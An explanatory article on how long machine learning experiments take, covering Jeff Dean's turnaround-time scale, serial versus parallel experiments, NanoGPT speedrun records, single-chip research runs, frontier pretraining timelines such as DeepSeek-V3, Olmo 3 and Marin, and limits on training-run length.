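# Experiment turnaround times and iteration cycles in machine learning research

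## What is a machine learning experiment, and why does its length matter?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers can seldom predict from theory whether a new idea will improve such a program, so they test it by experiment. They train one version with the idea and one without it, and compare the two. How long this takes depends mostly on the size of the model, from a few minutes for a tiny model on one chip to months for the largest commercial systems.

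Turnaround time is the calendar time between starting an experiment and having a result one can act on. It is the middle part of an iteration cycle, which runs from an idea to the decision about what to try next. The number of cycles that fit into a year limits how much anyone can learn by trial and error.

### What happens in a training run

A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI systems, is a mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, which researchers call parameters or weights. The simplest example in High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a write-up of a talk by the engineer who led the Google Brain research team, is a single artificial neuron with three inputs:

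y = max(0, −0.21x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.7x₃)

With the inputs 1, 2 and 1, this neuron outputs 1.09. Raising the last weight from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the output to 1.19. A real network connects many such neurons, and training is the search for weights that make the final outputs right.

The search is a loop. The program picks a random example with a known answer, runs the network on it, and nudges the weights so that the output moves closer to that answer. To say how far off the output was, the program computes a number called the loss. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The nudging method is gradient descent, which Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, describes as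 comparing actual with desired output and making small corrections to the parameters. For each weight w the rule is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w measures how the loss L changes when w changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Dean's 2016 slides on Google's software for building neural networks, *Large-Scale Deep Learning With TensorFlow*, include the code for a complete training run small enough to follow by hand. The model sorts images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and each of the ten possible digits has one weight per pixel plus a constant, which makes 7,850 parameters. The program runs 1,000 training steps on 100 images each, with a learning rate of 0.01. Researchers measure compute, the amount of calculation, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. This run needs roughly 5 billion FLOP, which takes a laptop about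 a second. Among the largest runs of the time, *Large Scale Distributed Systems for Training Neural Networks* (Dean and Vinyals, 2015) described a Google model with 1.15 billion parameters that trained for a week on 1,000 machines, using 10 million YouTube images.

Researchers can vary the digit model's hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses before training begins, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the 100 images per step. Training the model again at a learning rate of 0.02 to see whether the loss falls further is an experiment. Deleting the ten constants and retraining to learn how much they contributed is a type of experiment called an ablation. The weights in this program start at zero, so the only randomness is in which images are used at each step, but larger networks usually start from random weights as well. A number called the seed fixes these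 random choices. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at slightly different losses, so a small gap between two recipes may be due to chance.

Developers of large language models split training into two parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large general collection. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, for instance by training it on examples of good answers or rewarding it when it solves a problem. The split affects waiting times because a post-training experiment can start from an existing pretrained model. To study pretraining itself, researchers usually need a new run, so they mostly try a much smaller model first. Some experiments involve no training, such as testing a finished model on new questions.

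### One iteration cycle, from idea to next decision

Suppose a researcher suspects that duplicate web pages in the training text waste compute, and that removing them would lower a model's loss. The idea may have taken an afternoon or a month to arrive, and no one can schedule it. The researcher then writes a filter to find the duplicates. A careful researcher next does a throwaway run of a few minutes to check for bugs, because a bug that appears on the third day of a four-day run wastes all three days.

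On a shared cluster, the job now queues until enough chips are free, and jobs that need many chips tend to wait longer. Once the run starts, its length is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so 50,000 steps at 0.6 seconds each take 8 hours and 20 minutes. The comparison needs a second run without the filter, which can go at the same time if there are enough chips. When both finish, the researcher evaluates the two models on text that neither saw in training. Measuring a simple loss takes minutes, while a long set of tests can take hours.

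The time spent interpreting results is harder to measure. Even if the filtered model has the lower loss, the researcher still has to ask whether the gap is larger than the difference between two seeds, and whether the filter removed useful pages along with the copies. The researcher then decides whether to drop the idea, repeat the test, or try it on a bigger model, and the cycle starts over.

Thinking, coding and interpreting results take up a researcher's working hours. Turnaround time consists of the queue, the run and much of the evaluation, which continue overnight and at weekends without anyone present. When turnaround is long, researchers work on several projects at once.

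Researchers can shorten the wait by stopping a run early, but they may then misjudge the design they are testing. Dean and Vinyals showed captions from two versions of a program that describes photographs. For a picture of bananas and bottles, the initial version described a plate of food on a table, while the best version named the bananas and a bottle of wine. In a March 2016 Stanford lecture, available as a machine transcript on Hugging Face, Dean explained that such pairs came from the same model after less and more training. A researcher who had seen only the early captions could easily have discarded a good design.

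### Dean's scale of turnaround times

In the mid-2010s Dean regularly showed a slide headed "Experiment Turnaround Time and Research Productivity". It appeared in the tutorial that he and Oriol Vinyals, also of Google, gave at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2015, and Dean used the same wording in 2016 and 2017. The table lists the slide's four steps, with direct quotes in quotation marks.

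| Turnaround time | Effect on research, according to Dean and Vinyals |
|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | Researchers work interactively and get "instant gratification" |
| One to four days | "Tolerable", though researchers now start many runs side by side instead of working interactively |
| One to four weeks | Only "high value" experiments go ahead, and "progress stalls" |
| More than a month | "Don't even try" |

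Researchers work differently in the top two rows. A researcher who gets an answer within the hour can try a variation and use the result to choose the next one. With a wait of three days, the same person has to guess a batch of variations in advance and start them together. When a run takes several weeks, researchers can do so few that they drop ideas that seem likely to fail, including the few that would have worked. In the 2017 talk *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, Dean described "a very different qualitative feel" between a field where an experiment takes a month and one where it takes minutes or hours.

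His team built its tools around this view. One requirement in Google Research's *Computer Systems for Machine Learning* is that experiments on large, real-world datasets should take hours, not weeks. *Google AI Chief Jeff Dean's ML System Architecture Blueprint* (2018), an account of one of his presentations, justifies Google's faster training hardware on the grounds that a 30-day run would discourage most scientists from trying the experiment.

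The scale is a rule of thumb from one experienced manager, and the slides contain no measurements of research output. In the 2015 tutorial, the slide also helps make the case for the part that follows it, on how TensorFlow spreads training over many machines. The bottom row is out of date, because developers of the largest models now accept training runs that last months, though they make few of them and prepare for each with many shorter ones. Simple arithmetic supports the upper rows, so they don't depend on Dean's impressions alone.

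### Successive and parallel experiments

Someone who ran five-minute experiments back to back, day and night, could complete about 105,000 in a year, using each result to design the next. The limit is 365 for day-long experiments and 12 for month-long ones.

No person works like that, and the rest of the cycle also takes time. If coding, reading the result and choosing the next test add one hour to every round, the five-minute experimenter drops from 105,000 steps a year to about 8,100. The day-long experimenter drops only from 365 to 350, and the month-long experimenter's total barely changes. A faster computer would therefore help little when runs are very short, because the researcher's work takes up most of each round, but it would help much more than a faster researcher when runs are long.

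Running experiments in parallel increases how many a laboratory can finish, but not how many it can do in sequence. A laboratory that runs 100 day-long experiments at a time finishes 36,500 in a year, but it can use the results to choose new experiments only 365 times.

How much long experiments slow research depends on the question. Suppose a model's loss got worse at some point during the last 128 changes to its code, and every test takes a day of training. An engineer running one test at a time can try the version halfway through, learn which half contains the fault, and repeat, finding it in seven runs over seven days. With enough chips, the engineer can test all 127 intermediate versions at once and have the answer in a day, using 120 more runs to save six days. Running 11 tests at a time would take two days. Parallel runs can replace successive ones here because the engineer can list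 every possible answer in advance. That isn't possible when the next idea comes from something unexpected in the last result.

Researchers can also put many chips on the same run. In the method Dean called data parallelism, each chip (usually a GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once) holds a copy of the model, works on different examples, and contributes to a shared set of weights. Dean reported in 2016 that going from one GPU to fifty cut an image model's training time from 79.3 hours to 2.6, a speed-up of 30.5 times. Because the speed-up was less than fifty times, the faster run used 130 GPU-hours, 64 percent more than the slower run's 79.3.

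In 79.3 hours, the same fifty GPUs can run fifty experiments separately, with all the results arriving at the end, or work together on about thirty experiments in sequence, finishing one every 2.6 hours. Separate runs are better for a sweep over fifty learning rates. Sequential runs are far better for following up a surprising result, because the researcher can plan each run after seeing the last. Sharing each run among more chips sacrifices more of the total number of experiments, because the chips spend more time passing weights to one another and because larger batches of examples bring diminishing returns, as Dean told the Stanford class.

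Dean's 2017 slides, *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*, list both iterating quickly and running more experiments in parallel among the needs of research. They also describe an early attempt to automate the whole experiment cycle. One model generated ten designs for other models, the system trained all ten for a few hours, and the first model used their losses to learn to propose better designs. If each round took three hours, the system could complete eight rounds a day and test 80 designs. With ten times as many chips, it could test 800, but the first model would still have only eight chances a day to learn from the results.

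In some forecasts, the cost of training a capable AI depends on how quickly its task gives feedback. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expressed this as an "effective horizon", measured in data rather than time. It therefore matters a good deal to these forecasts whether AI research, where waits for results run from minutes to months, gives quick feedback.

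## How long do everyday experiments take?

In 2026, the quickest useful experiments on language models finish in under a minute and a half, while research runs on one or two chips often take from an hour to most of a day. A time in minutes means little without the number and type of chips used. Published times also tend to leave out steps such as compiling the code, testing the finished model and repeating the run.

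### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented short experiment is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its average loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8 percent for the correct next token (word piece). The model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The target loss comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose reproduction of small GPT-2 reached it in 45 minutes.

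Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the training time to three minutes by January 2025. It stayed there until July and then fell by another fifth, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a student who blogs as djdumpling describes how he and two classmates at Yale cut the time to 81.2 seconds in May 2026. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported a time of 77.5 seconds, reached with a system that proposes and runs its own experiments.

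| Date | Time to reach the target on eight H100s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Jordan |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Jordan |
| November 19, 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Jordan |
| January 16, 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Jordan |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | METR |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | djdumpling |
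| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Recursive |

The chips did not change over these two years, so the 35-fold gain came from better recipes, mostly by doing less calculation. Karpathy's version trained on 10 billion tokens to reach the target, while the three-minute version needed 0.73 billion. One of the larger improvements was Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Jordan estimates that it needs about two-thirds as much data for the same result and adds less than 2 percent to the running time. An analysis of the whole record history, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, estimates that improvements other than reducing calculation, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the speedup.

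Contestants wait longer than the record time because it excludes compilation, in which software translates the model's code into instructions suited to the chips before the first training step. Jordan warns that this takes around five minutes the first time. Some contestants had used a compiler setting that made the run about three seconds faster but added roughly 25 minutes of compilation, and Jordan banned it after the 21st record. Anyone testing a change to the model under that setting would have waited almost half an hour for the result of a three-minute run.

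Compilation can also happen in the middle of a run. Djdumpling's team tried starting on short passages of text and moving to longer ones, which should have saved about three seconds. Each change of length made the software compile the model again, and with three lengths the extra compiling took longer than the time the shorter passages saved.

Run times differ between machines even when the code is the same. The record that the Yale students set out to beat was about 81.8 seconds. The record-holding code took 80.4 seconds on their own machine, which had eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips, while the baseline they used for comparison took 85.9 seconds on eight H100s rented from another provider. This gap was several times larger than the improvement of about 0.6 seconds that gave them the record, so they had to compare old and new code on the same machine.

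### Matching GPT-2 in an afternoon

Karpathy also runs nanochat, a small, complete program for building a chatbot, which measures progress by the time it takes to match the largest GPT-2, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters. The comparison uses CORE, the average score on 22 language tests, where GPT-2 gets 0.2565.

OpenAI needed 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips to train GPT-2 in 2019, at a cost of about $43,000. When nanochat came out, Karpathy suggested renting a machine with eight H100s for around $24 an hour. Four hours of training produced a model that could hold a simple conversation, and the programmer Willison reported in *nanochat* that twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2. By the end of January 2026, the twelve hours had fallen to 3.04, for about $73, according to Karpathy, as quoted by Willison (2026). In March, a change of training data cut the time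 from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The software company Apidog reports a later record of 1.65 hours in its blog post *train your own chatgpt*.

On Dean's scale, the original GPT-2 run was at the edge of the range where researchers run only "high value" experiments. A researcher with one rented machine can now train several models of similar quality in a day and change the recipe after each run.

These times cover only the training steps and exclude evaluation and logging, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify. They are also times for a recipe that already works. Someone looking for a better recipe has to try many that turn out worse, and those runs never appear on a leaderboard. METR makes the same point about the speedrun, whose public history contains only successful ideas.

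### One or two chips, minutes to a day

Many research groups work on one chip at a time, and 2026 papers that report their running times show how wide the range is.

Small models with narrow tasks have the shortest runs. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the speedrun idea to models that learn to classify the rows of a table. The starting recipe took 74.32 minutes on a single L40S, a chip less powerful than the H100, and the best so far takes 0.92 minutes, about 81 times faster. The fast version trains on 3,648 artificial tables instead of 80,576, a 22-fold reduction, so the remaining factor of nearly four must come from processing each table faster. The starting recipe handled one table at a time in a slow number format, which probably left more room for such gains than in the NanoGPT speedrun.

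Researchers can often shorten an experiment by accepting a worse result. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model for visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Training it from scratch and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one H100, and it solved about 76 percent of the public test puzzles. A faster configuration took about 17 minutes and solved about 44 percent. Fourteen fast runs fit into the time of one slow run, so the fast version is attractive for trying out ideas, provided that ideas that improve it also improve the slow one.

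In image generation, the length of a run depends heavily on how many steps the model takes to make a picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans it up over many steps, each of which requires running the network. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) teaches such a model how strongly to steer each step toward the result the user wants. In the paper's runs on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, a full pass through the training data took 9.6 minutes with 50 steps per picture, 19.0 minutes with 100 and 38.7 minutes with 200. The number of passes fell from 20 to 15 to 5, so each run took between three and five hours. The paper's shortest run, on a different problem, took 1 hour and 8 minutes. The group used a shared cluster and a workstation with a single RTX 3090, a card sold mainly for computer games.

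Post-training a language model of a few billion parameters takes longer. *FlowEdit* (2026) trains existing models to reason better about problems that contain conflicting information. One run of 2,000 steps took about 15 hours, or about 27 seconds per step, on two H100s for a 4-billion-parameter model and on one for a 3-billion-parameter model. A speedrun step takes about 0.06 seconds, but the model is some thirty times smaller and is spread over eight chips. A FlowEdit run started at six in the evening finishes around nine the next morning, but answering the paper's questions took more than one run.

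### From one job to one experiment

Computing clusters count jobs. A job is one program submitted to run on a set number of chips. Researchers care about experiments, which usually take many jobs each.

FlowEdit reports its main result over three seeds, along with four ablations and four values of a setting that controls how much weight the new training signal gets. If each ablation and each value needed one run, that is 11 runs per model. For the larger model, these would take 165 hours, or nearly seven days, one after another, but they could all finish in 15 hours if 22 chips were free at once. The paper's reported total is several hundred H100-hours, which covers only the runs behind its published numbers and leaves out those lost to bugs and abandoned versions.

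The same multiplication happens in the speedrun, where each run takes a little over a minute. Losses vary from run to run, so the rules require enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. Djdumpling's team first tried every idea in a single run and dropped about a third of them because they were clearly slower or worse. The rest got about eight runs each, or roughly 11 minutes of training per idea.

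The idea that worked let the model learn how strongly to remove redundant information from its attention layers, the parts that combine information from different words. The students compared three versions of the code in ten runs each:

| Version | Training steps | Time | Average loss (target: 3.28 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.2794 |
| Existing record, cut short | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.2832 |
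| New idea, cut short | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.2787 |

Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds but left the loss above the target. Adding the new idea brought the loss back under the target but took about 1.1 seconds, leaving a gain of little more than half a second. Establishing that gain took the 30 runs in this table, about 40 minutes of training on eight chips. Those runs followed a couple of dozen other lines of work, most of which had failed. The number of jobs grows even faster with AI agents. When Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, had coding agents work on a version of the speedrun, the agents produced about 10,000 run logs.

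Short test runs and crashes also make the median job much shorter than the mean. Suppose a cluster completes 1,000 jobs in a week. Of these, 600 crash or get stopped after three minutes, 350 run for two hours, and 50 run for three days. The median job lasts three minutes, while the mean is 4 hours and 20 minutes. The 50 longest jobs, 5 percent of the total, use 83 percent of the machine time. The median reflects a researcher's usual experience of starting a job, which often fails within minutes. The mean is a better guide to how much hardware the laboratory needs. Neither measures the length of an experiment, because one experiment may include several three-minute failures and a three-day run.

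A short job can wait hours in a queue. For example, a machine might have eight chips, each running a separate job, with one, two, three and so on up to eight hours left. A new job that needs one chip starts in an hour. One that needs all eight, such as an 80-second speedrun attempt, has to wait eight hours for the last chip to come free. The other seven chips sit idle after their jobs finish, for a total of 28 chip-hours, unless the scheduling software fills the gaps with jobs short enough to finish in time. That requires an advance estimate of how long each job will take, which researchers often can't give. This is one reason for a group to keep a few chips outside the queue for quick tests, even if they sit unused at night.

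### When the test takes longer than the training

As training gets shorter, evaluation can become the larger share of the wait, even when it measures only a simple score.

Evaluation already takes longer than training in a speedrun for models that learn from relational databases, which are sets of linked tables. The record in *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) is 305.63 seconds on one H200, compared with 41 minutes and 20 seconds for the starting version. Training took 122.67 seconds and evaluation took 182.96, or 60 percent of the total. Doubling the training speed would cut the total by only a fifth.

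The record also shows a problem with checking progress at fixed intervals. At the first check, after 100 training updates, the model had already scored 0.871 against a target of 0.816, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It may well have passed the target earlier, but without an earlier check there is no way to know when. The authors recommend shortening the evaluation and changing its schedule before anyone works further on the training loop.

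Tests made of long tasks add much more time. To find out whether a new model can do several hours of work, a team has to let it attempt that work. With enough copies of the model, the team can run a hundred such tasks at once, but the test still takes as long as the slowest attempt. If that attempt takes eight hours, a team whose training run finished in the morning gets complete results that evening at best. Repeating each task to average out random variation takes more chips or more days.

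Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested how well 18 AI models do research by having them try to improve the optimizer in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The study included 153 attempts, each with eight H200s, and some lasted up to eight days. An eight-day attempt occupies 1,536 chip-hours. Prime Intellect contrasts this with OpenAI's speedrun test, which gives the model one H100 for less than a day.

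Running the test for more than a day reversed the ranking of two models in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which lists each model's best attempt and where lower scores are better. After 24 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro scored 3,100 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 3,125. By the end of their attempts, which both lasted about three and a half days, Kimi K3 was ahead with 2,930 to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro's 3,058. Claude Fable 5, the leader, improved from 3,010 after one day to 2,726 by the end of its 8.7-day attempt.

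## How long does a frontier model take, from first tests to final result?

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence when it comes out. Building one can take two years from the first plan to release, and the main pretraining run typically takes one to three months of that. Developers spend much of the time before the main run on smaller runs, and afterwards they need days to months for post-training and testing.

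### Two years of work on GPT-4.5

OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on February 27, 2025. In a recorded discussion that year about how they built it, members of the team said the project had started about two years earlier, according to the summary notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*.

About a year before the main run, the team began a series of derisking runs, medium or large trial runs that expose problems in advance. According to Timewell, a Japanese site that summarized the discussion, the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, and added new elements one by one. After each addition, it checked that the benefit held up at larger scale, because some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one or make it worse. Adding one element at a time shows which change caused a failure, but the team has to work in sequence.

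Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4, according to the web notes *GPT-4.5*.

*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that the model's training text ended in October 2023, 16 months before the release. The main run, post-training and safety testing probably all fell within those months, though the dates aren't enough to work out how long each took. GPT-4.5 was already less capable than competing models when it came out, according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*. A team that plans a model two years ahead has to guess what its competitors will offer by the time the model is finished.

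### Small models before the large one

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) more clearly describes the small tests that come before a main run. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active for any one token. The team first trained a "ladder" of smaller versions, starting at 365 million active parameters. To test a change, it trained several sizes with the change and compared them with the same sizes without it. If the evidence held across sizes, the change became part of the baseline for the next test.

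Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens. The main run used 30 trillion tokens, or about 865 tokens per active parameter, while most architecture tests used 100 to 200. Training a version with 2.6 billion active parameters on 150 tokens for each therefore takes about a thousandth of the main run's compute, so the chips for a two-month main run could complete roughly a thousand such tests in the same time.

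The team also measured time directly. One alternative design needed slightly less calculation than the baseline to reach the same loss, but the baseline got there in 82 percent of the time because it used the chips better. Microsoft AI mostly tests these models by their loss on nearly 40 private sets of text, which is faster than having them write out answers to questions. Small models also often fail written tests for trivial reasons such as formatting.

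The Allen Institute for AI worked in a similar way on Olmo 3, a family of language models published with its training data and code. The team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This saved time on the large model, but the team had to rely on small models to choose the recipe.

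### The main run

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough detail about its DeepSeek-V3 model to work out how long the training took. DeepSeek (2024) reported 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips:

2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 GPUs ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

Pretraining took 2.664 million of these hours, or about 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, or 2.4 days. Post-training took only 5,000, which the whole cluster could have done in less than three hours. It probably took much longer, because post-training has several steps and each may use only some of the chips. The 57-day total covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and ablations.

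Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Meta used far more chips, so the run did not take 11 times as long. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a researcher at Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI, wrote that large runs often take up to 90 days and gave Llama 3 as an example. To finish in 90 days, Meta would have needed an average of about 14,300 chips running at once.

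For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues reported time on the calendar, which includes delays that a count of GPU-hours can hide. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, which writes out its steps before answering:

| Stage of Olmo 3 | H100 chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first part | 512 | 9.5 days |
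| Pretraining, second part | 1,024 | 35 days |
| Further pretraining on selected data, including code and mathematics | Two runs of 512 | About 1.5 days, with evaluation |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 | About 1 day |
| Learning from example answers | Four runs of 256 | 36 hours, then about 12 hours of evaluation and checks |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 64 per run | 18 hours for a set of runs, but several days in practice |
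| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers | Not given | About 5 days |

At the team's quoted training speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the 5.5 trillion tokens of the two pretraining parts would have taken about 36 days instead of 44.5. The reported time includes restarts after crashes and other engineering problems, which probably explain most of the extra eight days. The run also stopped short of the 5.93 trillion tokens originally scheduled.

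### What a team learns before the run ends

Researchers get much of the feedback from a three-month run early. The program records the loss at every step, and the loss usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Bugs or a bad learning rate often show up within days. Researchers can also test checkpoints, copies of the model saved during the run, and go back to one if something breaks.

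A forecast of the loss curve helps a team tell whether a slowdown in improvement is normal. In spring 2026, the open research project Marin publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252 for a large model before training it. About a month after the run started, Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that it had finished with a better loss than predicted. Such forecasts come from smaller runs, and another of Marin's was within 0.2 percent of the result, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*.

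A good loss curve can hide a serious problem. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model trained for about 70,000 steps with brief jumps in the loss, from which it recovered. The team was reassured by comparing the curve with those of its other models. Marin wrote in its report on the jumps that the 32-billion-parameter model had a much lower loss for the same compute, although the training data and batch size also differed.

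The jumps got worse, and Marin documented each attempt to stop them. At about 56,400 steps the team tightened its limit on the size of the gradients, and at about 72,200 it also limited the size of the weight updates. By 80,000 steps neither measure was enough. The team went back to the checkpoint from that step and rebuilt the optimizer's stored history, which helped for a few thousand steps. It also tried a different optimizer, Muon, which eventually made the loss climb.

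Finally, the team changed the architecture in the middle of the run, adding a step that keeps certain values in the attention layers from growing too large. Training continued from the existing weights. The loss jumped once and recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps seen earlier did not return. Starting from scratch would have meant repeating 2.68 trillion tokens of training, about 42 percent of the final model's total. The team had considered adding this step at the start but left it out because an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run, which was larger than the final model, had both been stable without it.

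The team found other mistakes only near the end. After 160,000 steps, Marin trained for another 32,000 with more high-quality text and a falling learning rate. The model then did surprisingly badly on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The team found that the test questions had leaked into the training data in a different format, which made the model worse at the usual version of the test. A sudden shift in the training loss also suggested that the data was poorly shuffled. The team fixed both problems and repeated the last phase from step 160,000. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 percent, and a programming test score rose from 29.3 to 42.7.

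Together, the discarded last phase and the failed repairs used about 1.09 trillion tokens, or 17 percent as many as the final model's training. Hardware changes also interrupted the run. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that the run began on Google chips that could be taken back at short notice, and that the team moved to an older, dedicated system when spare capacity became scarce. DeepSeek, by contrast, reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

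### After pretraining

Researchers don't learn how a pretrained model will reason, follow instructions and use tools until they post-train it. They can get some of this feedback early by post-training trial versions of the model. Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 when they chose the data for the stage after the main pretraining run. They judged each candidate mixture partly by how well the resulting model responded to post-training.

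Post-training is also less predictable. The Olmo team ran four learning rates side by side when training on example answers, because it could not predict from theory which would work best for this model. The team evaluated the results before moving to the next stage. Because reasoning models write long answers, evaluation used a larger share of the chips than it had during pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is slow for a similar reason. The model has to generate many attempts at each problem before the training program can reward the good ones. In Microsoft AI's largest such job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated attempts and the other 768 updated the weights. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for programming, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities in a single model.

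Safety testing can run alongside development. Microsoft AI's testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour in successive versions of the model, using more than 2,170 scenarios over fifteen rounds, and used the findings to improve the training data while work continued. Problems they find in the last version can still delay the release.

### How long can a training run get?

Frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to an analysis of 38 models by Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that runs of more than about nine months would make little economic sense. Its *The Longest Training Run* explains that a developer with a fixed deadline must choose between starting earlier to train for longer and starting later to use better chips and training methods.

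A simple version of the argument gives Epoch's figure. Suppose the training progress that a given budget buys per day grows at a continuous rate g per year, and a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. A run that begins d years before the deadline achieves a total proportional to

d · e^(−gd)

This is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch estimates that better methods triple the value of compute each year and better chips multiply it by 1.35, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and 1/g is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If methods improved faster, the best length would be shorter, because a long run would use outdated methods for longer.

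The formula also suggests why developers might stop well before the limit. A five-month run achieves 88 percent of what the 8.6-month run does, and a three-month run achieves 67 percent. The last few months of a very long run therefore add little, and they make the team wait longer to learn what it has built and whether it must start again.

However, the argument depends on developers being unable to improve a run after it starts. Marin changed both its chips and its model's architecture mid-run, and Epoch itself expects developers to be able to add newly bought chips while training. The more they can upgrade during a run, the weaker the case for a limit becomes.

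Epoch expected frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a wide interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length grew 1.4 times a year, Llama 3's 90 days in 2024 would become about 176 days in 2026. Olmo 3's pretraining took 47 days, and Marin's 2026 run took about one month, but neither is a good test of the trend. Olmo 3 used less than a twentieth of Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours, and developers can finish smaller models faster. The leading companies seldom publish how long their largest runs take, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the trend has continued. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

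### How often do new models come out?

Even when a project takes two years, developers release new models much more often than that. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024, released it on December 5, and previewed its successor, o3, on December 20. It released o3 on April 16, 2025, according to a reader's comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. Counting GPT-4.5 in February, OpenAI made five such announcements in about seven months, an average of 54 days apart. o1 took 84 days to go from preview to release, and o3 took 117.

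Version numbers also reflect the pace. Microsoft AI's June 2026 report compares its model with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4. A new version number doesn't necessarily mean a new pretraining run, because a developer can post-train an existing model further and release the result under another name.

The Olmo team made Olmo 3.1 Think without a new pretraining run. After releasing Olmo 3, it continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 12 percent of what the main pretraining had taken. OpenAI, by contrast, scaled up pretraining for GPT-4.5. For most commercial releases in 2025 and 2026, developers have not disclosed which pretrained model they started from, so the share that needed a new pretraining run is unknown.

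## How far can one small experiment be trusted?

One small run is enough to show that a change is far better or far worse than the existing recipe. But many of the improvements researchers look for are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same recipe, and detecting them can take dozens of runs. This affects frontier models too, because developers choose much of a large model's recipe based on small tests.

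Researchers usually describe run-to-run variation by its standard deviation, s. When results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of runs fall within s of the average and about 95 percent within 2s.

### Where the differences come from

A result depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples, which the seed fixes. It also depends on how researchers split the examples into training and test sets, often at random, and on the hyperparameters, which they look for by trying a limited number of settings. Two runs can differ even when all of these are fixed. Chips that add many numbers in parallel don't always add them in the same order, so rounding gives slightly different sums, and the differences can grow over thousands of steps.

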